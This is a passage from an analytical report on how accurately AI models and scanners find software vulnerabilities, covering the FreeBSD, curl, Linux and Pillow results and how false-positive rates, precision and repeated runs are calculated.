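The models found the bug in the vulnerable function in all 20 of the runs that AISLE lists, but they also reported a bug in the repaired function in 13 of 19 runs. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b called both versions vulnerable every time. Their explanations were more useful than their verdicts, since they named the right buffer and the right missing check. But for the repaired function, the most common explanation was that the credential's length might be negative and so pass the new check. The length can't be negative, because FreeBSD declares it as unsigned in a separate header file. Even if it were signed, a negative length would fail the check, because C converts it to an unsigned number for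 the comparison.

AISLE suspects that its prompt nudged the models towards finding something. Models had similar trouble with a harmless Java program, which AISLE tried on more than 25 of them. The program appears to put a visitor's text into a database command, but it stores the text in a list and then takes out a different item. o3 got it right in all three attempts, describing the program as safe by accident, while many larger or newer models reported an injection flaw. AISLE describes the pattern as close to inverse scaling, meaning that small models did better than large ones, but one short program is weak evidence for this. AISLE's summary also lists every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 as a failure, although its detailed results give three of them partial or borderline passes.

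### From one function to a whole file

AISLE picked out the right function for the models and told them that the credential's length came from the network. In the OpenBSD test, it also suggested that they consider wraparound. AISLE accepts that its results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve by themselves, but argues that a well-designed harness narrows the search to snippets like these anyway, and that cheap models can then read everything.

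Slice shows that a program can do this kind of narrowing, at least for a bug its author already knew. But selecting a function doesn't prompt the model to consider wraparound, unless the harness includes that instruction for every function. A harness that covers a whole kernel will also give the model many functions with no bug in them. Results on the patched version of the function suggest that most of these models would report bugs in some of those too, and AISLE's own scanner does produce many false positives.

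Semgrep tested how much the narrowing matters by giving five models the whole source file containing each bug, with a plain request to find the vulnerability, and then repeating the test with only the vulnerable function. Each model had eight attempts at each task. The table shows how many attempts had a main finding that was at least partly right, according to Semgrep's run-by-run results.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
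|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

(For DeepSeek on the FreeBSD function, Semgrep's text reports no useful answers at all. Those figures match its whole-file results, so the text is probably mistaken.)

The models succeeded in 3 of 80 attempts when given the whole file, and in 66 when given only the function. Heelan saw a similar drop, from 8 finds to 1, when he gave o3 more code. The difference is slightly smaller than the counts suggest, because in seven of its eight whole-file attempts Opus reached the right FreeBSD function after first reporting something else, so someone who read past the first finding would have seen it.

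The "partly right" label in the OpenBSD column also obscures which parts of the bug the models found. Semgrep scored three components of that bug separately. When the models saw only the function, they identified the missing check in 32 of 40 attempts but the wraparound in 4. In one of those 4, DeepSeek named all three components and then concluded that the code was safe. So narrowing the scope made the suspicious line easy to find but barely helped with the harder reasoning.

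Semgrep concludes that a model works best when a conventional analyser first picks out the suspicious places. Its experiment doesn't fully test this, because a person who knew the answer picked the function. Data from both Semgrep and AISLE support the idea that a model alone is not enough, though both companies profit from that idea. Semgrep sells a conventional analyser, and AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities automatically.

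Semgrep also says its whole-file test follows Anthropic's method for Mythos, which is only partly true. Anthropic pointed each copy of the model at one file, but the model could then open other files, run the project and try again. Putting a long file in a single prompt, as Semgrep did, is a much poorer way to search.

### The curl reports of autumn 2025

curl is a program and library for transferring data over networks, with almost 180,000 lines of C. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent its maintainers a list of more than 200 possible bugs, which he had compiled mostly with an AI code scanner called ZeroPath. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes what followed in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025). The project already ran CodeQL, several other analysers and continuous fuzzing, and fixed everything they reported. Even so, the list led to about 50 separate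 fixes. Stenberg found remarkably few complete false positives, and most of the other entries were points too minor to bother with or matters of opinion. Rogers then sent two more lists, with 47 and 158 entries.

Nothing in this process ran curl. Rogers says in *Retrospective* that the scanners work from source code alone, and Stenberg observed that they did not even need a build. It is less certain that the runs relied only on reading. In *Hacking with AI SASTs*, Rogers reports that some of these products use CodeQL or pattern-matching rules, set loosely enough to produce many false alarms, and have a model investigate the results, though he says he doesn't really know how any of the products work inside. Level 3 is therefore the safest label for the curl reports, with the model doing what CodeQL alone had failed to do.

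Most of what the scanners found was not dangerous. Stenberg described mostly smaller bugs, with perhaps one or two real security flaws, in a message that Willison reproduces in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*. None of the 50 fixed bugs was critical, according to etn.se, although Rogers found critical ones in other software. ZeroPath's (2025) figure of 170 valid issues in curl is also a count of bugs. The episode shows that a model can find real mistakes in a large, heavily tested codebase without running the code, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can find serious vulnerabilities this way.

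Curl did receive confirmed vulnerability reports from AI systems in the same months, one from Google's Big Sleep team in August and one from AISLE in September. Stenberg didn't know how much of Google's report came from AI, and he didn't say whether either system ran curl. Neither report can count as a vulnerability found by reading code alone unless someone establishes that the system didn't run it.

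### Anthropic's finds and what the models could do

The best-known finds of 2026 came from models that could run code. Michael Lynch's *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a talk by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, who had found several remotely exploitable bugs in the Linux kernel. Carlini used a short script to run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once for every source file, each time with a prompt to find a vulnerability and a hint to look at that file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) emphasises how little oversight the agent needed.

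Carlini's typical set-up was level 4, though the script alone could be mistaken for level 2. The script lets the agent run any command without asking permission, and Carlini described the rest of the set-up in an interview, Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026). He typically put the agent in a container with a copy of the program compiled with AddressSanitizer, and asked it to read the source and produce an input that made the sanitizer report an error. The file name served mainly to make each attempt start somewhere different, and the agent was free to ignore it. For some projects, Carlini first had a model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting, and dropped the files rated 1 or 2.

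This is a simple and rather elegant way to select context, because the agent follows the code from wherever it starts and nobody has to fix a call depth in advance. It would work just as well for an agent that could only read code. Carlini's results can't show how well such an agent would perform, since his agents could test suspected vulnerabilities as they went.

With enough patience, a person reading the code could have found the kernel bug that Lynch explains at any time over 23 years. When one client holds a lock on a file and another requests it, the Linux NFS server refuses and sends a reply that includes the name of the lock's owner. The name can be up to 1,024 bytes long, which makes the reply up to 1,056 bytes, but the server writes it into a 112-byte buffer. According to the 2003 patch that introduced the buffer, 112 bytes was enough for the operations it covered, and locking would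 come later. Lynch's account doesn't show whether Claude connected these facts before or after running anything.

For some other bugs, the order of the model's steps is known. In February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that it had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. The model worked in a virtual machine with debuggers and fuzzers, so these runs were also at level 4. In Ghostscript, which processes PDF and PostScript files, Claude found nothing by fuzzing or by a first attempt at reading the code. It then read the project's change history, found a commit that had fixed a security problem, and looked for other places that called the same function without the fix. It found one, and only then built a file that crashed the program. In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, fuzzing also failed, so Claude searched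 the source code for `strcat`, a C function that joins pieces of text without checking whether the result fits. It found several calls in a row that could overflow a buffer.

In both cases the model found the bug by reading, and a crash then confirmed it. Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate what language models do better than other tools, so they may not be typical of the 500. Carlini argues more generally that the model was not just running a fuzzer. Most of the 500 came from projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service that has fuzzed open-source software continuously for years, so a bug that a fuzzer could easily reach would already be gone. He says the transcripts also make this clear. The argument is fairly strong, though an agent that reads the code, writes a better fuzzing set-up and leaves it running would also find bugs that OSS-Fuzz had missed.

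The other large Anthropic projects also belong at level 4. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a scan of nearly 6,000 C++ files that found 22 vulnerabilities with the help of "task verifiers", tools that let the model check its own work. Mythos could run OpenBSD when it found the SACK bug. That search took a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000 in total, though the successful run cost less than $50. AISLE's single calls in effect repeat the last small part of that search.

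### Which bugs suit a reader

The largest published count of what such systems find comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) reports that Unit 42's system, NOVA, examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities. Memory and calculation errors, the kind fuzzers traditionally find, made up 4 percent, or 8 percent when combined with resource management and denial of service. The remaining 92 percent included missing permission checks, path traversal (tricking a program into opening files outside the folder it should stay in), code injection, and server-side request forgery (getting a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf).

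Zou describes the discovery stage as largely static analysis, with several models reading each project. NOVA also used specialised analysis tools, and it accepted a finding only after running a working proof of concept in a clean environment. Outsiders can't check these findings because, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*, Unit 42 has not named any affected project or published a CVE number.

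Even if every finding is real, the 92 percent partly reflects which projects Unit 42 scanned. About 98 percent of them were written in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, languages that largely prevent memory errors. Only 39 were in C or C++, and these produced 1,925 findings. Zou says memory and resource problems dominated among them, but the fuzzer-friendly classes contain only 1,121 findings across all languages. Even if all of those came from C and C++ projects, at least 800 of the 1,925, or about 42 percent, must be of other kinds. The 42 percent is better evidence that these systems find things a fuzzer would miss than the 92 percent is.

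The kinds of bugs a project reports depend heavily on which ones it can verify. Nearly all the vulnerabilities Anthropic has published are memory errors, which Carlini and his colleagues concentrated on because a sanitizer can confirm them. Carlini later turned to web software, where the results included a serious database injection flaw in the publishing system Ghost.

NOVA's results also suggest that one pass by a single model finds only a fraction of the vulnerabilities in a codebase. On 14 projects, the most productive model confirmed 235 vulnerabilities, 185 of which no other model found. The least productive confirmed 139, of which 93 were unique to it. Zou takes this as a reason to use several models. Some of the difference between models may be due to chance, because Rogers found that scanners report different bugs each time they run on the same code. Zou doesn't report running one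 model several times, which would have shown how much.

Reading can find many of these bugs because they are contradictions between what the code does and what it is supposed to do, and a model can often learn the latter from a comment, a neighbouring function or its training. The scanners that Rogers used found that curl's telnet code failed to escape a special byte as the telnet protocol requires, and that its code for TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, accepted packets from any address in the middle of a transfer. curl doesn't crash in either case, so a fuzzer has nothing to detect. A permission check that exists in nine functions but is missing from the tenth is the same sort of bug. So is the Ghostscript flaw, where Claude could tell from the repaired function what the unrepaired code should have looked like.

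Models that read source code can also find bugs in code that seldom runs. Developers can build curl for many combinations of libraries and operating systems, and a conventional analyser checks only the combination that somebody has built. The scanners aren't limited to one build, and Stenberg thinks this is one of the main reasons they found so much. They found, for example, a memory leak on a path that curl takes only when the other side sends a security message of the wrong length. The leak had been in the source code for more than a decade, but no test had sent such a message.

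Some bugs need an input that nobody would produce by accident. The video library FFmpeg numbers the slices of each frame and uses 65,535 to mark places that belong to no slice. A frame with 65,536 slices contains a real slice with that number, so the decoder treats an empty place as a neighbour and writes outside its memory. Ordinary video uses a handful of slices, and fuzzers missed the bug for 16 years until Mythos found it. The image library CGIF similarly relies on the assumption that compressed data is never larger than the original. Opus 4.6 used the details of the compression method to construct data for which this is false. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues note that a fuzzer could execute every line and branch of CGIF and still miss the bug, because triggering it takes a very specific sequence of operations. Someone reading the code can work backwards from the assumption to an input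 that breaks it. Both models could also run the programs, but the idea for the input came from understanding the format.

Reading is weakest where the answer depends on something that isn't in view. ZeroPath's scanner regularly misread C macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands first, and reported bugs that the expanded code doesn't have. Shortly before he sent curl his first list, Rogers reported a mistake in its support for Kerberos over FTP. Stenberg agreed that it was a mistake, but it wasn't a vulnerability, because the feature was so broken in other ways that no attacker could have reached the mistake. Apparently nobody had noticed that the feature didn't work, and the maintainers deleted it.

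## How false positives are counted

The Kerberos mistake that Rogers reported to curl was real, but no attacker could reach it. Anyone who includes that report in an error rate has to decide whether it was a success or a false positive, and what to divide the errors by. Researchers and companies use such different denominators that two figures called "the false-positive rate" can measure unrelated things.

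### The formulas

If a model judges whether each function in a program is vulnerable, and the correct answers are known, each judgment has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a vulnerable function that the model reports, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a safe function that the model reports, and a true negative (TN) is one that it does not report.

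| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of reports that are real |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | Share of reports that are wrong (1 − precision) |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of vulnerable functions that the model reports |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of safe functions that the model leaves alone |
| False-positive rate | FP / (TN + FP) | Share of safe functions that the model reports (1 − specificity) |
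| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | One score that is low if either precision or recall is low |

The false discovery rate and the false-positive rate have the same numerator, and people often confuse them. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports a "false positive rate" of 86 percent for Claude Code, meaning that 86 percent of the agent's reports were wrong. Li and colleagues correctly call this measure a false discovery rate. Under the textbook definition, a false-positive rate of 86 percent would mean that the agent flagged 86 of every 100 safe pieces of code. Similarly, the "true positive rate" that Anthropic (2026) publishes for its open-source findings is precision, whereas textbooks use that name for recall.

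The choice of test code can also determine a rate in advance. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested models only on vulnerable functions, so false positives were impossible. The paper acknowledges that this makes precision 100 percent "by construction", and a program that answered "vulnerable" every time would have had a perfect score.

### Errors per report, per run and per function

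The false positive rate can vary widely with the denominator. In Heelan's smaller experiment, o3 made 8 correct and 28 false reports in 100 runs, so 78 percent of its reports were false, and it averaged 0.28 false reports per run. Calculating a rate per safe function also requires the number of functions in the prompt. If there were 100 (an invented figure), o3 had about 10,000 chances to flag a safe function over the 100 runs, and it did so in 0.28 percent of them.

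All three figures are legitimate. Someone reading a report can use the first to judge how sceptical to be, and a team can use the second to estimate how much triage another run would need. The third is the right one for estimating what would happen on a larger codebase, but few people publish it.

These figures don't measure how o3 behaves on code without a bug, because every prompt contained the Kerberos bug. Measuring that requires a patched version of the same code. AISLE used a repaired FreeBSD function in this way, and its models reported a vulnerability in 13 of 19 runs.

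### Why rare bugs make precision low

Suppose a program has 2,000 functions, of which 4 are vulnerable, and a model has 90 percent recall and 95 percent specificity. On average, the model will report 3.6 of the vulnerable functions and 5 percent of the 1,996 safe ones, or 99.8. Its precision is therefore 3.6 out of 103.4, or about 3.5 percent.

In general, if *b* is the share of functions that are vulnerable, *r* is recall and *s* is specificity, then

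precision = *rb* / (*rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates, so improving recall barely helps. A model that caught all four bugs would still have only 3.9 percent precision. Raising specificity to 99.5 percent cuts the false reports to about 10 and lifts precision to about 27 percent. Specificity would have to reach 99.8 percent for half the reports to be real.

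The same model would have a precision of 95 percent on a benchmark that pairs each vulnerable function with its patched version, because *b* would be one half. Precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore almost useless for predicting precision on a real codebase. Recall and specificity transfer better, but only if the safe functions in the benchmark are about as confusing as those in the codebase. Patched functions are probably more confusing than most safe functions.

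The scanner in *The History Is the Detector* (2026) uses rules mined from old vulnerabilities to list suspicious places in code, then has a model judge each one. In a scan of Pillow, a Python image library, GPT-5 mini received 8,115 candidates and flagged about 233 per run. Even if every flag were wrong, the false-positive rate would be below 3 percent. But the flags pointed to about 134 different places in the code, and a person would have to check each of them.

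### How many runs it takes to find a bug

If one run finds a bug with probability *p*, a run misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

o3 found the Kerberos bug in 8 percent of runs, so it would need 28 runs for a 90 percent chance of finding the bug at least once. With the larger prompt, its rate was 1 percent, and it would need 230 runs for the same chance.

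At 0.28 false reports per run, 28 runs produce about 8 and 230 runs produce about 64. The second figure is uncertain because the 0.28 rate comes from the smaller prompt. If Heelan's signal-to-noise ratio of 1:50 meant fifty false reports for each real one, the larger prompt produced about one false report per run, so 230 runs would produce about 230.

The estimate of *p* is also uncertain. Eight finds in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 percent, so the number of runs needed could be anything from 15 to 57, rather than 28.

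### What voting removes

One way to reduce false positives is to keep only findings that several runs report. This works well for bugs that a model usually finds. If each run reports a real bug 80 percent of the time and a particular false one 20 percent of the time, a majority vote over five runs has a 94 percent chance of keeping the real bug and a 6 percent chance of keeping the false one.

For a bug that a run finds 8 percent of the time, majority voting is worse than running the model once. Five runs have a 34 percent chance of finding it at least once, but less than a half percent chance of finding it the three times needed for a majority. The logoff bug appeared in one of Heelan's 100 runs, so even a rule requiring only two matching reports would have discarded it.

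In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude review ten small JavaScript applications, five times each, and compared the findings with those of Snyk's own static analyser. Of the 158 findings that matched the analyser's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. Keeping only findings that appeared in all five runs would have raised the share of matched findings from 50 to 86 percent, but would have excluded 24 matched findings.

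On Pillow, a majority vote would probably have discarded more of the real bugs. The researchers used an older version of the library with 21 vulnerabilities that its developers later fixed, 5 of which reached the model as candidates. A typical run reported one of the 5, and ten runs together reported 4. That is about ten correct reports spread over four bugs, so a majority vote would probably have kept one bug at most. The difference between the two tests makes sense if small demonstration programs mostly contain textbook flaws, which a model recognises nearly every time.

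This may also be why researchers disagree about whether repeated runs are worthwhile. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) finds that no model gave the same results in three identical runs, and recommends repeating every scan. *VulnLLM-R*, whose model mainly judges preselected functions, reports that parallel sampling was unnecessary.

### Whether the runs are independent

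For one bug, one model and one fixed prompt, independence is a fair assumption, because each run draws its random choices afresh. For a set of bugs, applying the formula to the average detection rate gives the wrong answer. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the correct version, which computes the chance for each problem separately and then averages the results. Suppose a run finds one bug 15 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time. Applying the formula to the average rate of 8 percent predicts that 28 runs will find 90 percent of such bugs. In fact, 28 runs will almost certainly find the first bug but have only about a one in four chance of finding the second, for an average of 62 percent.

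Repeated attempts make slower progress when more of the problems are hard. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of failing any single mathematics problem falls exponentially with repeated attempts, but the average failure rate falls much more slowly when some problems have a tiny success rate. The ten Pillow scans look similar, with the second adding about 32 new findings and the third about 18. Together, the scans produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one.

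For some bugs, *p* is effectively zero. Sixteen of Pillow's 21 known vulnerabilities never reached the model, mostly because no rule picked out the right place, so more runs would not have found them. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) tested five models on a web application with 27 flaws like the message board's, where one user can open another's records. All five models missed 19 of the flaws in every scan. Kimi K2.7 found 16 percent of the flaws in an average scan and 26 percent across five scans combined. GPT-5.5 found the same 15 percent each time. The extra flaws Kimi found typically appeared in only one or two of the five scans, so a majority vote would have removed them.

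Verdicts within one run can also depend on each other. The Pillow scanner gave GPT-5 mini its candidates in small batches, each from a single file. Across the ten scans, the verdict on 509 candidates flipped between "bug" and "false positive". These candidates came from only 153 of the 1,345 batches. When one verdict in a batch flipped, the others tended to flip with it, but there was no such connection between batches. Treating every candidate as an independent trial therefore underestimates how much the results vary by chance.

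### Which reports count as real

All these calculations depend on an answer key that may be incomplete. In all 25 runs on one of Snyk's test applications, Claude reported a database injection in a function that only prints the command and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. In all 25 runs on another, it reported an injection in a function that deletes an item from a real database. Tal and colleagues acknowledge that this second flaw is probably real, but Snyk's analyser missed it. The benchmark counts both reports as unmatched, and voting can't distinguish them. These two findings account for 10 of the 21 unmatched reports from Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort.

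When a real vulnerability is missing from the answer key, a correct finding can be counted as a false positive, which makes precision look too low. Researchers ran several harnesses on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library. OpenAI's Codex harness reported 52 findings, 22 of which matched vulnerabilities that the developers later disclosed. Its precision is 42 percent if the other 30 are false, but nobody has shown that they are. A longer answer key can raise or lower recall. Anthropic's harness found none of the nine vulnerabilities in the first key, but *The History Is the Detector* credits it with 15 of the 64 in a longer one.

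A scanner's precision often depends heavily on whether bugs that no attacker can exploit count as false positives. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers accepted one, classed another as "just a bug", and classed three as false positives because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. Precision was 20 percent for vulnerabilities and 40 percent for bugs of any kind. The gap can be much wider. If a scanner claims 50 vulnerabilities, of which 5 are real, 40 are ordinary bugs and 5 are not bugs, its precision is 10 percent when only vulnerabilities count and 90 percent when all bugs count. A maintainer who wants better code could reasonably prefer the second figure, but only the first measures how well the scanner finds vulnerabilities.

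A model can also overrate the severity of a valid finding. Anthropic reports that of 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical, 90.6 percent were valid, but reviewers rated only 62.4 percent high or critical.

Counting duplicate reports of a real bug as correct raises precision without adding new bugs. Heelan's 8 correct reports all describe the same bug. Counting that bug once lowers precision from 22 percent to 3.4 percent (1 in 29), assuming the 28 false reports were all different. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered its published total of reported findings after discovering that many were duplicates of its other findings. The security company VulnCheck doubts Anthropic's true positive rate of 91.4 percent because the public ledger contains more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Duplicates can be real bugs, so this is a weak argument against the rate itself, but it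 is a good reason not to read the rate as the share of reports that led to a new fix.

A "won't fix" is a report that the maintainers decline to act on. Anthropic counts it as a true positive if the reviewing firm confirmed the finding. Under that rule, the three reports about documented behaviour in curl might have counted as true positives if an outside reviewer had judged them first. Stenberg's rule gives lower precision and depends on what the maintainers consider their responsibility.

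### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A report can also name the right function but the wrong bug, which can lead a developer to repair the wrong line. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`. The actual bug was in a call to `strncpy`, which the model had described as good practice.

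To measure how often models reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason, the researchers gave ten models 114 real vulnerable functions and their patched versions, along with related code from the same project. They used two prompts, a general one for finding vulnerabilities and one that named the type to look for. Each model had to give a verdict and a root cause, and GPT-5 compared that cause with one that human experts had checked. Across both prompts, 30 percent of the correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation. GPT-5 sometimes misjudged the explanations, but correcting for the error rates found in a hand-checked sample would only lower the figure to about 29 percent.

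For the leading models (Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1), F1 was about 60 to 65 percent when only the verdict had to be right, and about 29 to 50 percent when the cause had to be right too. Even the higher range is below the 67 percent that a program would have scored by always answering "vulnerable", since half the functions were vulnerable and it would have had 50 percent precision and 100 percent recall. Across all ten models, only 52 percent of verdicts were correct. That is close to guessing, so it isn't surprising that many of the correct verdicts had bad explanations.

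The size of the drop depends partly on how wrong explanations are scored. Suppose a model flags 70 of 100 vulnerable functions, 21 of them for the wrong reason, and also flags 40 of the 100 patched versions.

| How the 21 reports count | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| As missed bugs | 55% | 49% | 52% |
| As missed bugs and false reports | 45% | 49% | 47% |

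Lu and colleagues use the second rule. The third is closer to a developer's experience, since a report with the wrong cause still takes time to investigate. Lu and colleagues also score patched functions leniently. If a model calls one vulnerable but raises a different concern from the repaired bug, or recognises the repair, they can count the verdict as a true negative. This is fair if the other concern is real, but otherwise it leaves a false alarm out of the count and overstates precision.

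The explanations also got worse when the researchers altered 100 small artificial programs by renaming variables, adding code that never runs and making other changes that left the bug intact. With the general prompt, the average F1 for correct reasoning fell from 53 to 27 percent. Common mistakes included ignoring an existing check that ruled the bug out and misreading the logic inside a single function. In a separate exploratory test, Claude Code and Codex, which could fetch other project files themselves, reached 78 and 81 percent, though probably on a different set of functions.

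Semgrep's tests on the web application gave much better results. When Semgrep repaired a flaw that a model had found, the report disappeared on the next scan every time, and the models still reported 78 to 100 percent of their findings after the variables were renamed. These models were newer, but the test was also easier because Semgrep could only repair flaws that the models had already found. Most of those were in the file-download code, where this kind of flaw is a standard tutorial example.

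## How often reading-only runs are wrong, and why

Most published error rates for AI bug-finding come from coding agents that could run code as well as read it. Researchers seldom report which commands an agent used, so it is hard to tell how many of its mistakes come from reading. Studies of models that could only read code are rarer and smaller, and most used models that were cheap or are now old.

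### Two coding agents on eleven web applications

In a 2025 study, Semgrep's researchers tested Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) and OpenAI's Codex (running o4-mini) on 11 open-source Python web applications totaling more than 800,000 lines of code. They used a script to prompt each agent to look for one kind of flaw at a time. They then checked all 445 findings by hand and tested most of them on running software.

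| Kind of flaw | Claude Code, real / reported | Codex, real / reported |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past the login | 6 / 58 | 5 / 37 |
| Access to other users' records | 13 / 59 | 0 / 5 |
| Path traversal | 5 / 36 | 8 / 17 |
| Database injection | 2 / 38 | 0 / 5 |
| Server-side request forgery | 8 / 65 | 8 / 23 |
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in another visitor's browser) | 12 / 74 | 0 / 28 |
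| All | 46 / 330 | 21 / 115 |

Overall, 86 percent of Claude Code's findings and 82 percent of Codex's were false. Semgrep concludes that such agents understand context well but follow data through code poorly. Claude Code did best on unauthorized access to other users' records, usually caused by a missing check, and worst on database injection, which requires following a visitor's input through several functions. The evidence that the agents understand context well is thin, because ten of the 13 real access flaws came from a single application, in which every such report was correct. In the other ten applications, only 3 of 49 such reports were correct.

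Both agents could execute code. Semgrep started Claude Code with an option that skips all permission prompts and Codex in its "full-auto" mode, so these were level 4 runs. Semgrep asked the agents to trace each flaw from the application's entry points, explain it and repair it, but did not ask them to test anything, so the findings probably came mostly from reading.

The prompt may also have raised the error rate by telling the agents that somebody had already reported several flaws of the kind in question, whether or not anyone had. Some of the false findings were harmless, such as advice to rewrite a database query that was already safe. Others would have done damage. In several cases, the agent's fix made a web page escape text twice and display it wrongly.

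Semgrep's researchers also misjudged many of the reports about other users' records, which looked right until they tried them on a running application. A study that checks findings only by reading them will therefore tend to overstate precision.

### Eleven tools on twenty-four projects

Li and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026, with newer models. They used eleven tools to scan 24 projects and parts of projects in C, C++ and Java, including several sections of the Linux kernel. Two of the tools were again Claude Code, now running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, now running GPT-5.4. The researchers disabled internet search but left the agents' other tools on, so these runs were also at level 4. In the logs they describe, the agents searched through files, but the researchers don't report whether the agents compiled or ran anything.

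Codex reported 44 vulnerabilities, of which 9 (20 percent) were false. Claude Code reported 131, of which 103 (79 percent) were false. Codex therefore found more real vulnerabilities (35 against 28) with a third as many reports. Li and colleagues attribute part of this difference to effort, since Codex used its tools about 32 times per report and Claude Code about 21 times.

Codex also graded the findings, which is a concern because it scored far better than the other tools. For each tool and project, the researchers checked by hand up to five findings that Codex had labelled real and up to five it had labelled false. Codex never had more than five of either in one project, so these checks should have covered all 44 of its own reports. Across all tools, 94 percent of the checked labels were right. A more serious problem is that these checks also consisted of inspecting code, so the 20 percent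 may be too low for the reason Semgrep discovered.

Five of the other tools were research systems that build a language model into a fixed procedure and never run the code. Their results were much worse. In IRIS, a model labels the functions where untrusted data might enter or do harm, CodeQL looks for paths between them, and the model reviews the paths. With GPT-5.4, 79 percent of IRIS's warnings were false. In RepoAudit, a model follows paths from preset starting points. With GPT-5.4, 95 percent of its warnings were false, and it cost an average of $85 per project. The traditional analysers did no better than the agents. CodeQL's warnings were false 77 percent of the time on the Java projects and 86 percent on the C and C++ ones.

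Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the 24 projects contain, so these rates don't show how many the tools missed. To measure that, Li and colleagues used a separate collection of 265 known vulnerabilities. Claude Code found 192 of them and Codex found 165. Both probably benefited from having seen some of these bugs in training. Even so, each found fewer than half of the 25 use-after-free bugs, the kind o3 found in ksmbd.

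### A scanner that can only read

AISLE built its scanner, nano-analyzer, to test whether cheap models could find bugs without being told where to look. The scanner sends every source file through three stages.

1. A model writes a briefing on the file, covering what the code does, where untrusted data enters and which buffers have a fixed size. It does not look for bugs yet.
2. A second call receives the file, the briefing, a worked example and a set of questions about common mistakes. It returns candidates, each with a severity, and the program drops any below medium.
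3. In triage, a model judges each remaining candidate several times as valid, invalid or uncertain, with the help of text searches through the rest of the code. An arbiter, also a model, settles unclear cases.

No stage of the scan runs any code, so it is at level 2 at most. AISLE scanned the FreeBSD kernel, which has 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, and hundreds of findings survived triage. The company reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings and found "a number" of real bugs, including a memory error that had been in the networking code for about 26 years. AISLE admits that the triage lets through false findings and rejects real ones, but it did not publish a precision figure.

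In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent tester clearbluejar describes running AISLE's scanner on about 50 files and 20,000 lines of FreeBSD code containing CVE-2026-4747, the credential overflow that Mythos had found. The first run used Gemma 4 31B, an open model that fits on one consumer graphics card. It produced 157 candidates, of which 30 survived triage as "valid". clearbluejar compared all 30 with the source and found one real defect, a deadlock in which a function tries to take a lock it already holds. The run missed the credential overflow. Gemma had analyzed the right function but classified it as safe.

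A second run, using GPT-OSS-20b, produced 173 candidates and 21 "valid" findings, which again did not include the overflow. This time the scan had reported it, but the three triage rounds rated it uncertain, valid, and uncertain, and the scanner dropped it along with 46 other uncertain findings.

Both misses were partly bad luck. Gemma reported the overflow in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding passed triage in 11 of 14 further attempts. Gemma spots this bug about 95 percent of the time, but a single run of each model could have suggested that neither was good enough. The false positives are harder to attribute to bad luck, since a single run produced 29 of them.

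### The rates side by side

The newest rate comes from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects at the maintainers' request. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November 2026. The maintainers accepted 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and 3 as not bugs. They rejected the remaining one, which had the problem backwards and suggested a fix that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The reports came with programs to reproduce the problems, so the service must have been able to run curl.

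The Mythos scan of curl in May 2026 is the most recent scan that appears to have relied on reading code. The method note Stenberg quotes describes several copies of the model reading files in parallel, without conventional analysers, and a second look at the source before any finding was reported. It doesn't mention running curl.

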